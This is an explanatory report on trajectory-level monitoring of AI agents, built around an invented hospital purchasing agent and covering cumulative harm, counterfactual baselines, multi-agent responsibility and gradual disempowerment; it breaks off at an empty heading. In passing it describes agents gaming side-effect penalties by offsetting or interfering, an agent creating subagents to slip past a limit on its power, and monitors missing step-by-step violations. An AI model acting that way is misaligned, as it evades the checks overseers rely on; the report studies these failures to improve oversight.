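# Trajectory-level checks on an AI system's actions: dependence, slack and tipping points

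## What is a trajectory-level check, and why is judging single actions not enough?

An AI agent receives a task in ordinary language and carries it out through actions that a language model chooses along the way, such as querying a database, writing a file, sending an email or placing an order. Organisations that deploy agents mostly control them one action at a time. A filter inspects each message, a permission system allows or blocks each tool, and a manager signs off large payments. A trajectory-level check tests the whole sequence of actions, or their cumulative effect. The case for such checks is that a long run of acceptable actions can lead to an outcome that people would have refused if it had been proposed as a single action.

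The word "trajectory" can have a narrower or broader meaning. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) use the execution path, a series of steps that each have a type, an input and an output, all of which a log can record. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) also include the timing and context of the actions, the system's adaptations, and changes in the people or institutions involved. They warn that the stored history captures only part of this. Questions about dependence need the broader meaning, because a log of an agent's orders would not show that a buyer has forgotten how to negotiate with a supplier. A trajectory is therefore the sequence of a system's actions over time, together with the accompanying changes in its surroundings.

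This report uses an invented example throughout. A hospital group hands its purchasing to an AI agent for 24 months. The agent tracks stock levels, compares offers and orders everything from gloves and saline to spare parts for ventilators. The group's rules require it to buy only from approved suppliers, stay under the price ceiling for each item, keep within the department's budget and meet the clinical specification. Every order obeys every rule, so an auditor could read the entire file without finding an order to object to.

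Suppose the group wants to be sure its own staff could still run purchasing without the agent. That condition is the check's criterion. Nobody can observe it directly, so the group needs an indicator, a measured quantity that gives evidence about the criterion, such as the time staff take to place a day's orders by hand. It also needs an alarm threshold, the reading at which the monitor must act. The group should set the threshold beforehand, since anyone who sets it after seeing the readings can easily place it just beyond them. A reading also means little without a baseline, the state of affairs to which the group compares the present.

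A monitor can put five questions to the record of such a system:

- Are alternatives narrowing, so that people can no longer take, at acceptable cost, courses of action that used to be open to them?
- Is dependence building, in the sense that people are losing the ability to do without the system, as distinct from enjoying the benefit of having it?
- Is slack running out, meaning the spare stock, time, money or attention that can absorb an error or a shock?
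- Does the system control a bottleneck, a point through which an activity must pass and for which there is no adequate substitute?
- Is a tipping point near, a level beyond which a change feeds itself and does not reverse when the earlier conditions return?

No established standard combines the five. The measures come from AI safety, economics, engineering, ecology and medicine, and researchers developed many of them without AI systems in mind.

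### How acceptable steps add up

If a rule forbids any single action from removing more than 3% of what is left in a reserve, twelve actions that each remove 2% will all pass. Together they remove 21.5% of the reserve, since 0.98¹² is about 0.785. The rule would not flag even twelve hundred such actions. A monitor who compares the reserve with its starting level, and acts once the loss reaches 10%, would act after the sixth action, when 11.4% has gone.

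Keeping the total loss over twelve actions to 10% would require tightening the limit per action to one minus the twelfth root of 0.9, or about 0.87%. For a thousand actions, the limit would be about 0.01%. A limit that low would stop a good deal of ordinary work, and whoever sets it has to know in advance how many actions there will be. That is hard to know with agents, because Kaptein and colleagues have seen paths that range from a handful of steps to thousands.

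The sum is correct only if nothing refills the reserve between actions. If a delivery replaces each 2% before the next action, twelve actions leave the reserve where it started. Whether small effects accumulate therefore depends on the surroundings as much as on the system, so an inspector who looks only at the action cannot tell whether they will.

Harm of this kind can also come from the order of the steps, without any shrinking quantity. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and allowed to email an outside address, but doing the first and then the second can leak data. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) formally describes this pattern, in which each action is safe in its immediate context but the run as a whole violates a safety property. Kaptein and colleagues explain why the usual controls miss it. A permission system grants "read the database" and "send email"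 separately, regardless of what the agent did earlier. Human approval covers the current action, while the violation may lie in the steps that led to it, and an overloaded reviewer may approve every request. Their paper is conceptual and has no experiments, and two of its three authors list a company, Kyvvu, among their affiliations. But *PASTABench* (2026) gives a similar account of current guard models, the programs that screen an agent's actions. They typically process decisions one by one, which makes cumulative risk hard to detect, and *PASTABench* adds that some tools that do examine a whole run give a verdict only after it ends.

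Dhodapkar and Pishori also measured the difference. They ran Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's language model, through 40 office tasks in a simulated environment and collected 357 runs. They then compared monitors on 72 held-out runs, 38 of which ended in a violation. A language model that judged each step with no memory of earlier ones caught 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of the safe runs. When given the three most recent actions, it caught 57.9% but raised false alarms on 47.1%. Their own monitor kept a running record of the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful tool it had used, and whether anyone could still undo its actions. It caught 94.7% and raised false alarms on 11.8%.

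That is a large gap, but the comparison somewhat favoured the monitor with the running record, because much the same rules that updated the record also labelled the runs as violations. The rules were based on which tools the agent used and could not inspect the content of a message, so an agent that removed customers' details before emailing a summary might still be labelled a leaker. The runs were also short, between 2 and 25 steps. They support the claim that memory helps a monitor within one task, but they don't show that it helps over a purchasing agent's 24 months, when much of what changes is outside the log.

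### Forbidden states

In *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, Basir (2026) proposes listing the states that society will not accept and calling a system's operation responsible if and only if none of them is reachable. In computer science, a state is reachable if some sequence of permitted moves leads to it from the starting state. A chess position, for example, is reachable if some series of legal moves produces it, however foolish the moves.

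He expresses this with Petri nets, diagrams that engineers use to model processes that run side by side. A Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which consume tokens from some places and add tokens to others whenever they "fire". An arrangement of tokens over the places is a marking. If M₀ is the starting marking of a net N, and M_bad is the set of forbidden markings, the requirement reads

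Reach(N, M₀) ∩ M_bad = ∅

In words, the net cannot reach any forbidden marking from its start.

A reserve can be modelled as a very small net. A place called "stock" holds 100 tokens, a transition removes one token each time it fires, and every marking with fewer than 80 tokens is forbidden. Twenty-one firings would bring the stock to 79, so the system fails the definition even before it has removed a token. If a guard disables the transition once the stock is down to 80, the forbidden markings become unreachable and the system passes. With a second transition that refills the stock instead of the guard, the system would still fail, because the definition covers every permitted sequence, however unlikely, including the one with no refills.

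Basir's more realistic case is a public agency that scores benefit claims or parole cases for risk. Caseworkers defer to the score because it saves time. Managers write it into their procedures. Supervisors cut back on audits because the system seems reliable, and engineers retrain the model on records that its earlier scores helped shape. Each move is defensible, but the net contains a loop that leads to the forbidden state, in which the agency's reliance on the score exceeds its capacity to review it.

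The definition is clear, and it allows a design to be judged before deployment, which inspecting single actions cannot do. But a proof about a Petri net is only about tokens. Applying it to the real world depends on a function, φ, that assigns a state of the social world to each marking. Basir assumes φ and provides neither a procedure for measuring it nor data from a deployment. In the agency example, one place holds tokens for "institutional reliance", and he suggests that an extra token could correspond to a new template, a routing rule, or a dashboard that rewards agreement with the score. This leaves open how many tokens a memo is worth and at what count reliance outruns review. In his other worked example, a city's traffic control, the forbidden states are defined by limits on queues, reliance and emergency capacity, but the limits have no numerical values. The net may also leave out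 a transition that exists in real life, such as staff forgetting a skill or a supplier closing. In that case, proving that the net cannot reach the forbidden markings does not prove that the real system cannot reach the states they represent.

Basir describes a social state space whose dimensions change as the system operates. This is hard to reconcile with a net whose places a designer chose before deployment. He lets governing bodies revise the net, but each revision requires a new proof.

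A smaller problem is computational. Basir favours Petri nets partly because analysts can work out what is reachable in them, and for ordinary nets an algorithm can always do this. But his safeguards include inhibitor arcs, which let a transition fire only when a certain place is empty. *On Petri Nets with Hierarchical Special Arcs* (2017) explains that two such arcs are enough to make reachability undecidable, which means that no algorithm can determine it for every net of that kind. A modeller can make it decidable again by arranging the arcs in a hierarchy, or by capping the number of tokens in every place so that the net has finitely many markings. Careful modelling can therefore avoid this problem, but not the one with φ.

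Basir also claims that if a forbidden state is reachable, sustained autonomous operation will eventually find a path to it. He states a weaker theorem, that neither the system's objectives nor oversight after the fact can guarantee that it stays out. The stronger claim requires unlimited time and a chance of entry that does not fade. A hospital manager needs to know the risk within a stated period, which can't be worked out from reachability alone. If the chance is one in a million each month, the risk over 24 months is about 0.0024%. If it starts at 1% and halves every month, the total never exceeds 2%, however long the system runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori's model likewise implies that every unsupervised agent eventually violates safety, because every state has some route into violation and there is no route out. Yet their estimates for system administration tasks put the chance of a violation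 within five steps below 5% from any state.

Basir's concept of "reachability pressure" is closer to what a monitor could use. It is how near the present state is to the forbidden ones if operation continues. He proposes to track it with counters, clocks and alarms but gives no formula. The five questions are meant to estimate that nearness from stocks, prices, response times and staff performance, which an organisation can measure without first building a net.

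### The same argument at the scale of a society

Basir's list of unacceptable states includes institutional lock-in and the loss of human agency. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that ordinary, piecemeal adoption of AI could bring a whole society to such a state. They start from the observation that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, audiences and soldiers. AI offers a competitive substitute for human labour and thought in one function after another, and each substitution can make sense to whoever makes it. As the need for people falls, institutions face less pressure to look after them, and explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice weaken too. Losses in one domain lead to losses in others, since economic power shapes politics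 and culture. Human influence could eventually be lost in a way that is effectively irreversible. On their account, this could happen without any AI system seeking power or several systems coordinating.

This is a position paper, and it does not measure how far the process has gone. Its conclusion depends heavily on whether legal rights keep their force once the institutions that honour them no longer need the people who hold them. Someone who thinks that constitutions and property law would still hold then can accept most of the earlier steps and reject the conclusion.

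According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (June 2026), Kulveit and colleagues think researchers should learn to distinguish AI that extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence, find the thresholds or tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised, and measure which interventions work. The same paper still calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. Without that definition, nobody can say which quantity the threshold should apply to. Some physical and biological systems show critical slowing down before a tipping point, meaning they recover more and more slowly from small disturbances, but we would need separate evidence that human influence behaves the same way.

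RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with the researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, offers one candidate for such a threshold. He describes "agenda control", in which an AI system casts no vote but shapes which options people see. The threshold is reached when AI has shaped all of the options. People would still make every decision, and a record of their approvals would show no problem because it would not include the options nobody saw.

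There is some evidence that individual users are moving in the direction Kulveit and colleagues fear. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tracked signs of disempowerment in real conversations with an AI model. Markers of reliance and dependency rose modestly over the period, and the share of conversations in which the user showed moderate vulnerability reached about 4% by November 2025. Severe cases stayed rare. The sample included only conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, so a change in who gives ratings, or in the troubles people bring to the model, could explain the rise even if the model's effect on users stayed the same.

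### Trajectory neglect, and a caution

Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for the underestimation of harms that depend on a history of use, in a field that prioritizes vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents. They imagine a person who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who samples single replies would approve them all. But over many sessions the assistant keeps endorsing the same account, in terms that increasingly fit what the person accepts, and other readings of the quarrel become harder to consider.

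Li and colleagues trace the neglect of slow harm to three sources. First, slow harm has no striking moment. Investigators can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a gradual loss of confidence leaves nothing comparable to examine. Second, its cause is hard to establish. A user who grows more isolated while talking to an assistant may be isolated because of it, may have turned to it because they were already isolated, or both. Third, researchers must choose an outcome, a duration and a baseline to measure slow harm, which they can skip when testing single outputs. Li and colleagues say these difficulties are not evidence that the harm is absent. They also say their scenario illustrates a possible risk and does not show that such trajectories occur in every system.

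Li and colleagues warn just as firmly against the opposite mistake of treating repeated use as evidence of harm in itself. People seek advice to change what they think or do, and they also learn through repetition. The paper cites a study of AI companions in which use across a week brought momentary reductions in loneliness. It also cites a four-week experiment on chatbot use in which the conditions assigned to participants had no significant effect. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did fare worse, but the amount of use was not randomised, so the experiment cannot show that the extra use caused this.

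They ask that an assessment name an adverse outcome and then examine how that outcome relates to the use of AI. They also propose signals for early detection, including recommendations that grow steadily narrower and repeated unwarranted endorsement, but these are candidates that still need validation, which should count both false alarms and missed cases.

The same standard applies to the hospital group. If its staff pass more orders to the agent each month, that may only mean that the agent buys well. For the increase to count as a finding, the group has to say what harm it fears, such as a day when the agent fails and nobody can restock the operating theatres, and show that this harm has become more likely than it would have been without the agent.

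## Compared with what, and how much of the change is the system's doing?

To say that the agent has made a shortage in the operating theatres more likely, the hospital group needs to know how likely a shortage would have been without it. Evaluators call what would have happened without an intervention the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, so evaluators estimate it from a group or period that the intervention did not affect, as the UK government's *Magenta Book Test and Learn Annex* explains. Before looking for such a group or period, the hospitals have to decide what "without the agent" means. At least four answers are reasonable, and the choice can determine whether an alarm goes off.

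### Three baselines from research on side effects

Three of the answers come from attempts to train AI agents not to damage their surroundings. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

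Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the agent's action, r is the task reward, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state has moved from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The baseline can be the starting state, or the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted or had done nothing at the latest step. The last is the stepwise inaction baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues credit to Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli.

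Krakovna and colleagues tested all three in toy grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. An agent penalised for departures from the starting state has a reason to keep the sushi uneaten, and with two of the three distance measures it learned to take the dish off the belt, which the researchers call interference. With the third measure, the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did, so it gained nothing by interfering.

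The never-acted baseline removes that problem, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it creates another. In a second grid world, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had never acted, the vase would be broken, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. This behavior, called offsetting, is why researchers proposed the stepwise baseline. A stepwise penalty applies to each change once, when the agent makes it, so undoing the change later doesn't reduce the penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline for a similar reason.

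Offsetting is a problem in training, when the agent's reward depends on the reading. A monitor who only records the reading gives the agent no reason to put the vase back, so the main argument for the stepwise baseline is weaker when checking a deployed system, unless the vendor tunes the system to pass the check.

### Four readings of one falling stock

Suppose the hospital group starts with 40 days' supply of saline. Each month the agent lowers its target stock by half a day to free up money, and a regional shortage reduces the stock by another quarter of a day. After 24 months, 22 days' supply is left. "Doing nothing" here means leaving the targets where they are. Suppose also that if the purchasing staff had stayed in charge, they would have noticed the shortage, ordered earlier and ended with 38 days. The alarm threshold is a gap of 5 days between the baseline and the actual stock. The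 gap grows at a steady rate for every baseline except the stepwise one.

| Baseline | Baseline stock after 24 months | Gap | Month in which the alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 40 days | 18 days | 7 |
| Agent never acted | 34 days | 12 days | 10 |
| Agent did nothing this month | 22.5 days | 0.5 days | never |
| Staff kept purchasing | 38 days | 16 days | 8 |

A monitor who compares the stock with its starting level blames the agent for the 6 days of stock lost to the shortage. The monitor could also miss real harm. If a glut would have raised stocks by 10 days and the agent had sold the extra, the level would look unchanged. *Quality in policy impact evaluation*, another UK government guide, says that before-and-after designs typically give the least confidence in attributing a change to a policy.

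The stepwise reading never exceeds half a day because each month's comparison starts from the stock that earlier cuts have left. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that this baseline leaves out every action before the previous step. A monitor could add up the readings. Here, the 24 gaps of half a day add up to 12 days, the same as the never-acted gap, because each cut takes effect at once and the effects are additive.

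Delayed effects are harder to handle. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 remedy is to simulate the world forward with and without the action, and to penalize the agent immediately for the difference. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) showed in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that this can fail too. In their example, an agent has to open a door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The paper recommends running the baseline from the beginning instead.

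The purchasing agent could do something similar by letting a contract with a second supplier lapse. If the agent could still renew late, a stepwise monitor would record no further loss in any month the agent failed to do so, because "doing nothing" already includes the lapse.

Lindner and colleagues agree that people want a system to undo its effects by closing the door, but not by putting the vase back on the belt. The open door is a by-product of getting to the shop, whereas the intact vase was the point of the task. They argue that no existing baseline distinguishes the two cases, and they suggest using a causal graph to work out which states follow from completing the task. This is still only a proposal, and they say it is unclear how to extend it to tasks without a distinct goal, which would include buying supplies month after month.

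Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, discuss running the "do nothing" comparison over a limited window as a compromise. In the saline example, a six-month window shows a gap of 3 days, which is below the threshold, while a twelve-month window shows 6 days, which is above it. Any window shorter than ten months would show a gap below the threshold. They caution against going back too far, because people may have made decisions that rely on an old change, and reversing it could hurt them. For example, a hospital might have turned an empty storeroom into a ward. This is a good reason not to reverse the change automatically, but not a reason to leave it out of the measurement.

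The never-acted and stepwise baselines both depend on what counts as doing nothing. If the agent placed no orders and nobody stepped in, the saline would run out after 40 days, and almost any purchasing would look good by comparison. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated this difficulty in 2018 with a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would crash the car, so a stepwise penalty would not apply if the driver spilled coffee in it. Lindner and colleagues add that the never-acted baseline can also be unsafe if the agent takes over a car that is already moving.

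Whoever chooses the default action can choose one that makes the system look better. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which is about pricing the risk of agents' actions, addresses this by writing the default action for each situation into the contract, so the operator can't pick another after seeing the charge. A hospital group could also fix its default actions in writing when it sets its alarm threshold.

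### The practice that the system replaced

The fourth row of the table is usually closest to the decision an organisation faces. The hospital group chose between an agent and its staff to do its purchasing, so the relevant comparison is with how the staff would have done.

The chance to make that comparison is quickly lost. *RehearsalBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models forecast the effects of changes in a company, cites the Commonwealth Bank of Australia's July 2025 announcement that a voice bot would replace 45 customer-service roles. Nobody observed how long callers would have waited under the old roster. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, therefore tells evaluators to document business as usual precisely before the AI system is introduced. For purchasing, that would mean recording stock levels, prices paid, the number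 of suppliers and the time staff need, while staff still do the work.

Even a good record from before the launch slowly turns into another starting-state baseline, because the staff might since have got better or the group might have cut their budget. A monitor that compares the system with the staff would also fail to flag any harm the staff would have done themselves. If they too would have let the saline fall to 22 days, the gap would be zero even though the hospitals would be just as exposed. So the group also needs a safe minimum that does not depend on who does the buying.

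### Estimating the comparison from a staggered introduction

When an agent works inside software that can be reset, researchers can run the alternative, which they can't do with a regional market for saline. *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores the environment to its state before a chosen step, substitutes another action and lets the agent carry on. It compares the success rate over five such continuations with the rate over five that keep the original action. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) randomises interventions at points within a run, and distinguishes between an intervention's effect when others may follow it and its effect when none do.

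The hospital group could instead switch the agent on at half of its hospitals in January and at the other half a year later. Suppose the early hospitals go from 40 days' supply to 31 over that year, while the later ones, where staff still do the buying, go from 42 to 41. Looking only at the early hospitals gives a loss of 9 days. Comparing the two halves at the end of the year gives a difference of 10. A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts one change from the other:

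(31 − 40) − (41 − 42) = −9 − (−1) = −8

On this estimate the agent cost the early hospitals 8 days' supply, compared with what staff would have held.

*Fused Extended Two-Way Fixed Effects for Difference-in-Differences With Staggered Adoptions* (2023) states the two assumptions behind the calculation. The first, parallel trends, is that both halves would have changed by the same amount without the agent. If the early hospitals volunteered because their managers were already cutting stock, and would have lost 4 days anyway, then the agent accounts for only 5 of the 9 days lost. The second, no anticipation, is that hospitals don't respond to the agent before they get it. If the later hospitals stop reordering because they expect the agent soon, and lose 4 days instead of 1, the estimate falls to 5 days, although the agent's real effect is still 8.

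Selection of the first kind is common. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studied 5,414 multinational firms that could buy GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, from January 2023. Early adopters had been hiring more workers each month before Copilot existed. Hiring also fell even among firms that never adopted the tool, where the average monthly hiring rate dropped from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024. Anyone who compared an adopter only with its own past could have blamed Copilot for a similar drop.

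Raymond and Dillon avoided this selection problem by using the dates on which firms reviewed their existing contracts with GitHub, which the firms and GitHub had set before Copilot existed. A review made Copilot easier to buy because the firm's lawyers and budget holders were already involved. A year after their review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and their monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower. The review didn't change most firms' decisions about adopting Copilot, so the effect on the firms whose decisions it did change must be larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that these firms cut quarterly technical hiring by 29%.

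That last step also assumes that reviews affect hiring only through Copilot. Raymond and Dillon tested this by checking cases where Copilot could not have had an effect. Reviews before the launch did not change technical hiring, and later reviews did not change the hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals. This makes budget cycles an unlikely explanation. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, though the finding does little to promote Copilot.

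Without an outside source of variation like the review dates, even good checks may not show how much of a change the system caused. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) estimated the effects of adopting Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When the adoption date was moved twelve months earlier as a test, the estimated effect was zero, as it should be, and controlling for developers' earlier activity left the estimates unchanged. But the paper concludes that these checks can't show whether developers adopted the tool when their projects were about to change anyway.

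*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) instead reports that hidden selection would have to be 7.82 times as strong as selection on the measured variables to explain away its finding that code was reworked more after Copilot arrived. That is reassuring only if the measured variables are a fair guide to the unmeasured ones.

Slow effects also create a problem in the second year. Suppose the early hospitals lose another 9 days and the later ones, which now have the agent, also lose 9. Using the early hospitals as the comparison gives −9 − (−9) = 0, so the estimate misses an effect that is still growing. Economists call this a forbidden comparison, and *Good Controls Gone Bad* (2024) explains that the usual regression for staggered dates can include such comparisons when effects differ between units. Newer methods compare each group only with places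 the system has not yet reached, but none remain after the last hospital switches over. A group that worries about slow change should keep a few hospitals without the agent for longer, even if that is inconvenient.

### Randomised access, and the people who drop out

Drawing the dates by lot keeps managers who volunteer early from skewing the comparison. Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, show that when the dates are random, the standard difference-in-differences estimator is unbiased for a weighted average of the effects. The UK guidance also suggests randomising who gets access at all, or giving everyone access and randomising who receives encouragement or training to use it.

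Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, randomly gave customer-service staff at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, access to an assistant that drafted diagnoses and solutions. Staff could ignore the drafts, so the researchers estimated both the effect of having access and the effect of using the assistant among staff who did so because they had access. Comparing users with non-users directly would have mixed the assistant's effect with any other differences between the two groups. The assistant made chats faster and raised customers' ratings, but it did not significantly change how many customers came back with the same problem within three days.

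Ni and colleagues also note that the staff worked independently and that one person's performance did not directly affect another's. Randomised comparisons need similar independence between units. Suppose two hospitals draw on one store of saline and only one of them has an agent. The agent's extra orders lower the stock available to both hospitals, so comparing their stock levels shows no difference, even if the store is nearly empty. Randomising whole stores, each with all the hospitals it serves, would fix this but would leave far fewer units to compare.

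Participants can also undermine random assignment by avoiding the condition they dislike. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tried to repeat an experiment in which experienced software developers submitted tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. In the first round, in early 2025, AI made tasks take 19% longer. The second round began in August 2025 with 57 developers, but many others declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were withholding some tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

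METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed to the refusals. With AI, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time and new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because the missing people and tasks were the ones that stood to gain most from AI. The comparison becomes harder to run as people come to value the tool more, which is a reason to randomise early when checking a long deployment.

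### Outages and bans

An outage takes a system away at a time its users did not choose. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used ChatGPT outages to test whether investors relied on it, and concluded that a significant number did. The method assumes that nothing else affecting the outcome happens at the same time. This assumption can fail, because big news can create enough demand to bring down a service. In a similar study, *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (2026), Xiaoxue He compared trading in five-minute intervals and found that the result held after excluding days with company news or major economic announcements. A placebo test found no significant effect.

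Bans last longer, and people in other countries can serve as a comparison group. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) studied Italy's ChatGPT ban by comparing Italian financial analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same firm, so that news about the firm reached both. It also used AI-text detection to check that the Italians' use of AI had fallen. This design assumes that no other event affected only the Italian analysts. A short ban may end before people adjust. *Beyond Code* (2025) cites a study that found that losing ChatGPT had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output from users in Italy within a short window.

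An outage shows the effect of losing a system, which can differ greatly from the effect of never having had it. Suppose staff placed 100 orders a day before the agent arrived, the agent places 110, and staff manage 60 during an outage. Orders fall by 50 a day, but the agent had added only 10. The other 40 are orders that staff could place before and now can't, at least at short notice.

### When no single agent is the cause

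Suppose four hospitals each have their own purchasing agent and share an emergency reserve of 30 days' supply. The safe minimum is 10 days. In one bad week each agent draws 7 days' supply, which is within its own limit, and the reserve falls to 2 days.

Lawyers often test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's act. Without any one of the four agents, the other three would still have drawn 21 days from the reserve, leaving 9. That is below the minimum, so the breach would still have happened. By this test no single agent caused the breach, although together they plainly did. The test also assumes that the other three would not have changed their orders, which may be wrong if each agent can see the level of the reserve.

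Looking at the steps in order is no better. The level falls from 30 to 23, 16, 9 and 2, so the third draw crosses the line. A stepwise monitor would single out the agent that made that draw, although it took the same amount as the others and only happened to come third.

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation, treats the agents evenly. Each agent's share of responsibility is the fraction of all possible orders in which its draw causes the breach. Here the third agent to draw always causes the breach, and each of the four comes third in a quarter of the orders, so each bears 25% of the responsibility.

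The shares of responsibility need not be equal. If one agent draws 13 days and the others draw 5 each, the reserve still ends at 2, but the breach requires the large draw and at least two of the small ones. The agent with the large draw causes the breach whenever it comes third or fourth, so its share is half, and the others get a sixth each.

The same method can divide the size of the shortfall. With four equal draws, the reserve ends 8 days below the minimum. The first two draws add nothing to that shortfall, the third adds 1 day and the fourth adds 7, so each agent's average over the four positions is 2 days. A "but for" calculation would attribute 7 days to each agent, because removing any one agent's draw cuts the shortfall from 8 days to 1. The amounts attributed to the four agents would then total 28 days, which is 20 more than the actual shortfall.

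This is useful for deciding who pays to refill the reserve, but less useful as an alarm. In general, calculating it requires knowing what would have happened with every possible subset of the agents. Four agents have 16 subsets and 40 have about a trillion, though symmetry or sampling can reduce the work. The answer would also depend on guesses about how the agents react to one another.

Monitoring the group as a whole requires only one number, the level of the reserve. A rule that no draw may take the reserve below 10 days would allow the first two draws, cut the third from 7 days to 6 and stop the fourth. Nobody would need to work out which agent was to blame. But the rule would favour whoever orders first, which could leave the neediest hospital with nothing. The hospitals could instead agree on a quota of 5 days each, but some of the reserve would then sit unused in a week when only one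 of them needed it. So monitoring the group is the better way to raise an alarm, and dividing responsibility among the agents can help afterwards, when the hospitals renegotiate their limits.

### Which unit to count

The reserve example depended on counting four agents together. Every monitor needs a unit of account, the set of actions whose effects it adds up. The unit could cover one session, one agent over its whole deployment, all copies of a model, or all of one vendor's customers.

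A single session is the easiest unit to log, and it is the right one for a leak of confidential data that begins and ends within one task. It is too small to track a reserve that dozens of sessions draw down. Counting by agent can also fail. Naiff and Goel describe an agent that gets around a limit on its own power by creating subagents, because a measure defined for the original agent leaves out their actions. A purchasing agent that hands orders to helper programs would create the same gap, even without intending to evade anything. The account should therefore include whatever the agent starts or instructs.

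Another problem is that copies of one model may react to the same news in the same way. Suppose each of the four agents has a 10% chance of making a 7-day draw in a given week. If they act independently, the chance that three or more do so in the same week is about 0.37%. If they are copies that always act together, it is 10%, or about 27 times as high. Each agent's own record would look the same in both cases. Real copies have different instructions and data, so the true figure would probably be between the two, and a monitor can estimate it only from records from several hospitals.

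One vendor may also serve hospitals in different groups that all buy from the same factory. Each group could then find its own orders modest even though the vendor's customers together take most of the output. But effects measured at one level can't simply be scaled up to the next. Raymond and Dillon warn that their figures describe firms, not the whole economy. The total effect could be smaller, because candidates whom the adopting firms turn away may find work elsewhere, or larger, because some firms may grow at the expense of competitors.

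A wider unit can also hide harm. If four hospitals have 36, 34, 34 and 0 days of saline, the average is 26 days, which looks adequate even though the fourth hospital has none. The sensible choice is to count everything that draws on the same stock, and to measure the level at each place that could run out. For saline, that may mean counting every customer of one factory and measuring each hospital's stock separately. For the purchasing staff's ability to work by hand, the right unit may be a single department.

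## Are people's alternatives narrowing?

When the hospital group handed its purchasing to the agent, eight approved suppliers could sell the group saline. Suppose that 24 months later the agent buys from only four of them, because those four made the best offers on the days it ordered. The group has paid less for its saline and has never run short. It may also have lost something, depending on how valuable the other four suppliers were as unused alternatives.

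### What an unused alternative is worth

Suppose a buyer has to choose between option A, which is certain to be worth 10, and option B, which is equally likely to be worth 0 or 30. A buyer who has to commit now should take B, which is worth 15 on average. A buyer who can wait to learn B's worth will take B if it is worth 30 and A if it is not, which gives 20 on average. Keeping both options open is therefore worth 5, even though the buyer ends up using A only half the time.

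Keeping A open is valuable because the buyer doesn't yet know what B is worth. If B had a 90% chance of being worth 30, committing to it now would give 27 on average and waiting would give 28, so keeping A open would add only 1. The spare option is worth most, about 6.7, when B's chance is one in three and the two options look equally good. It is worth nothing if the buyer will learn nothing more before choosing. Spare options also cost money to maintain, and a group that pays 6 to keep an option worth 5 would be better off dropping it.

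The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher formalised this in 1974. According to Li's summary in *Metis AI* (2026), they showed that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the capacity to act differently later has a positive "quasi-option value". Li argues that standard optimisation treats such a decision as a one-shot calculation, underweights this value and so commits too early. An optimiser could include the value of waiting, as the arithmetic above does. But the purchasing agent's instructions cover price, specification and budget, and keeping an idle supplier improves none of them.

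### Measuring what is still reachable

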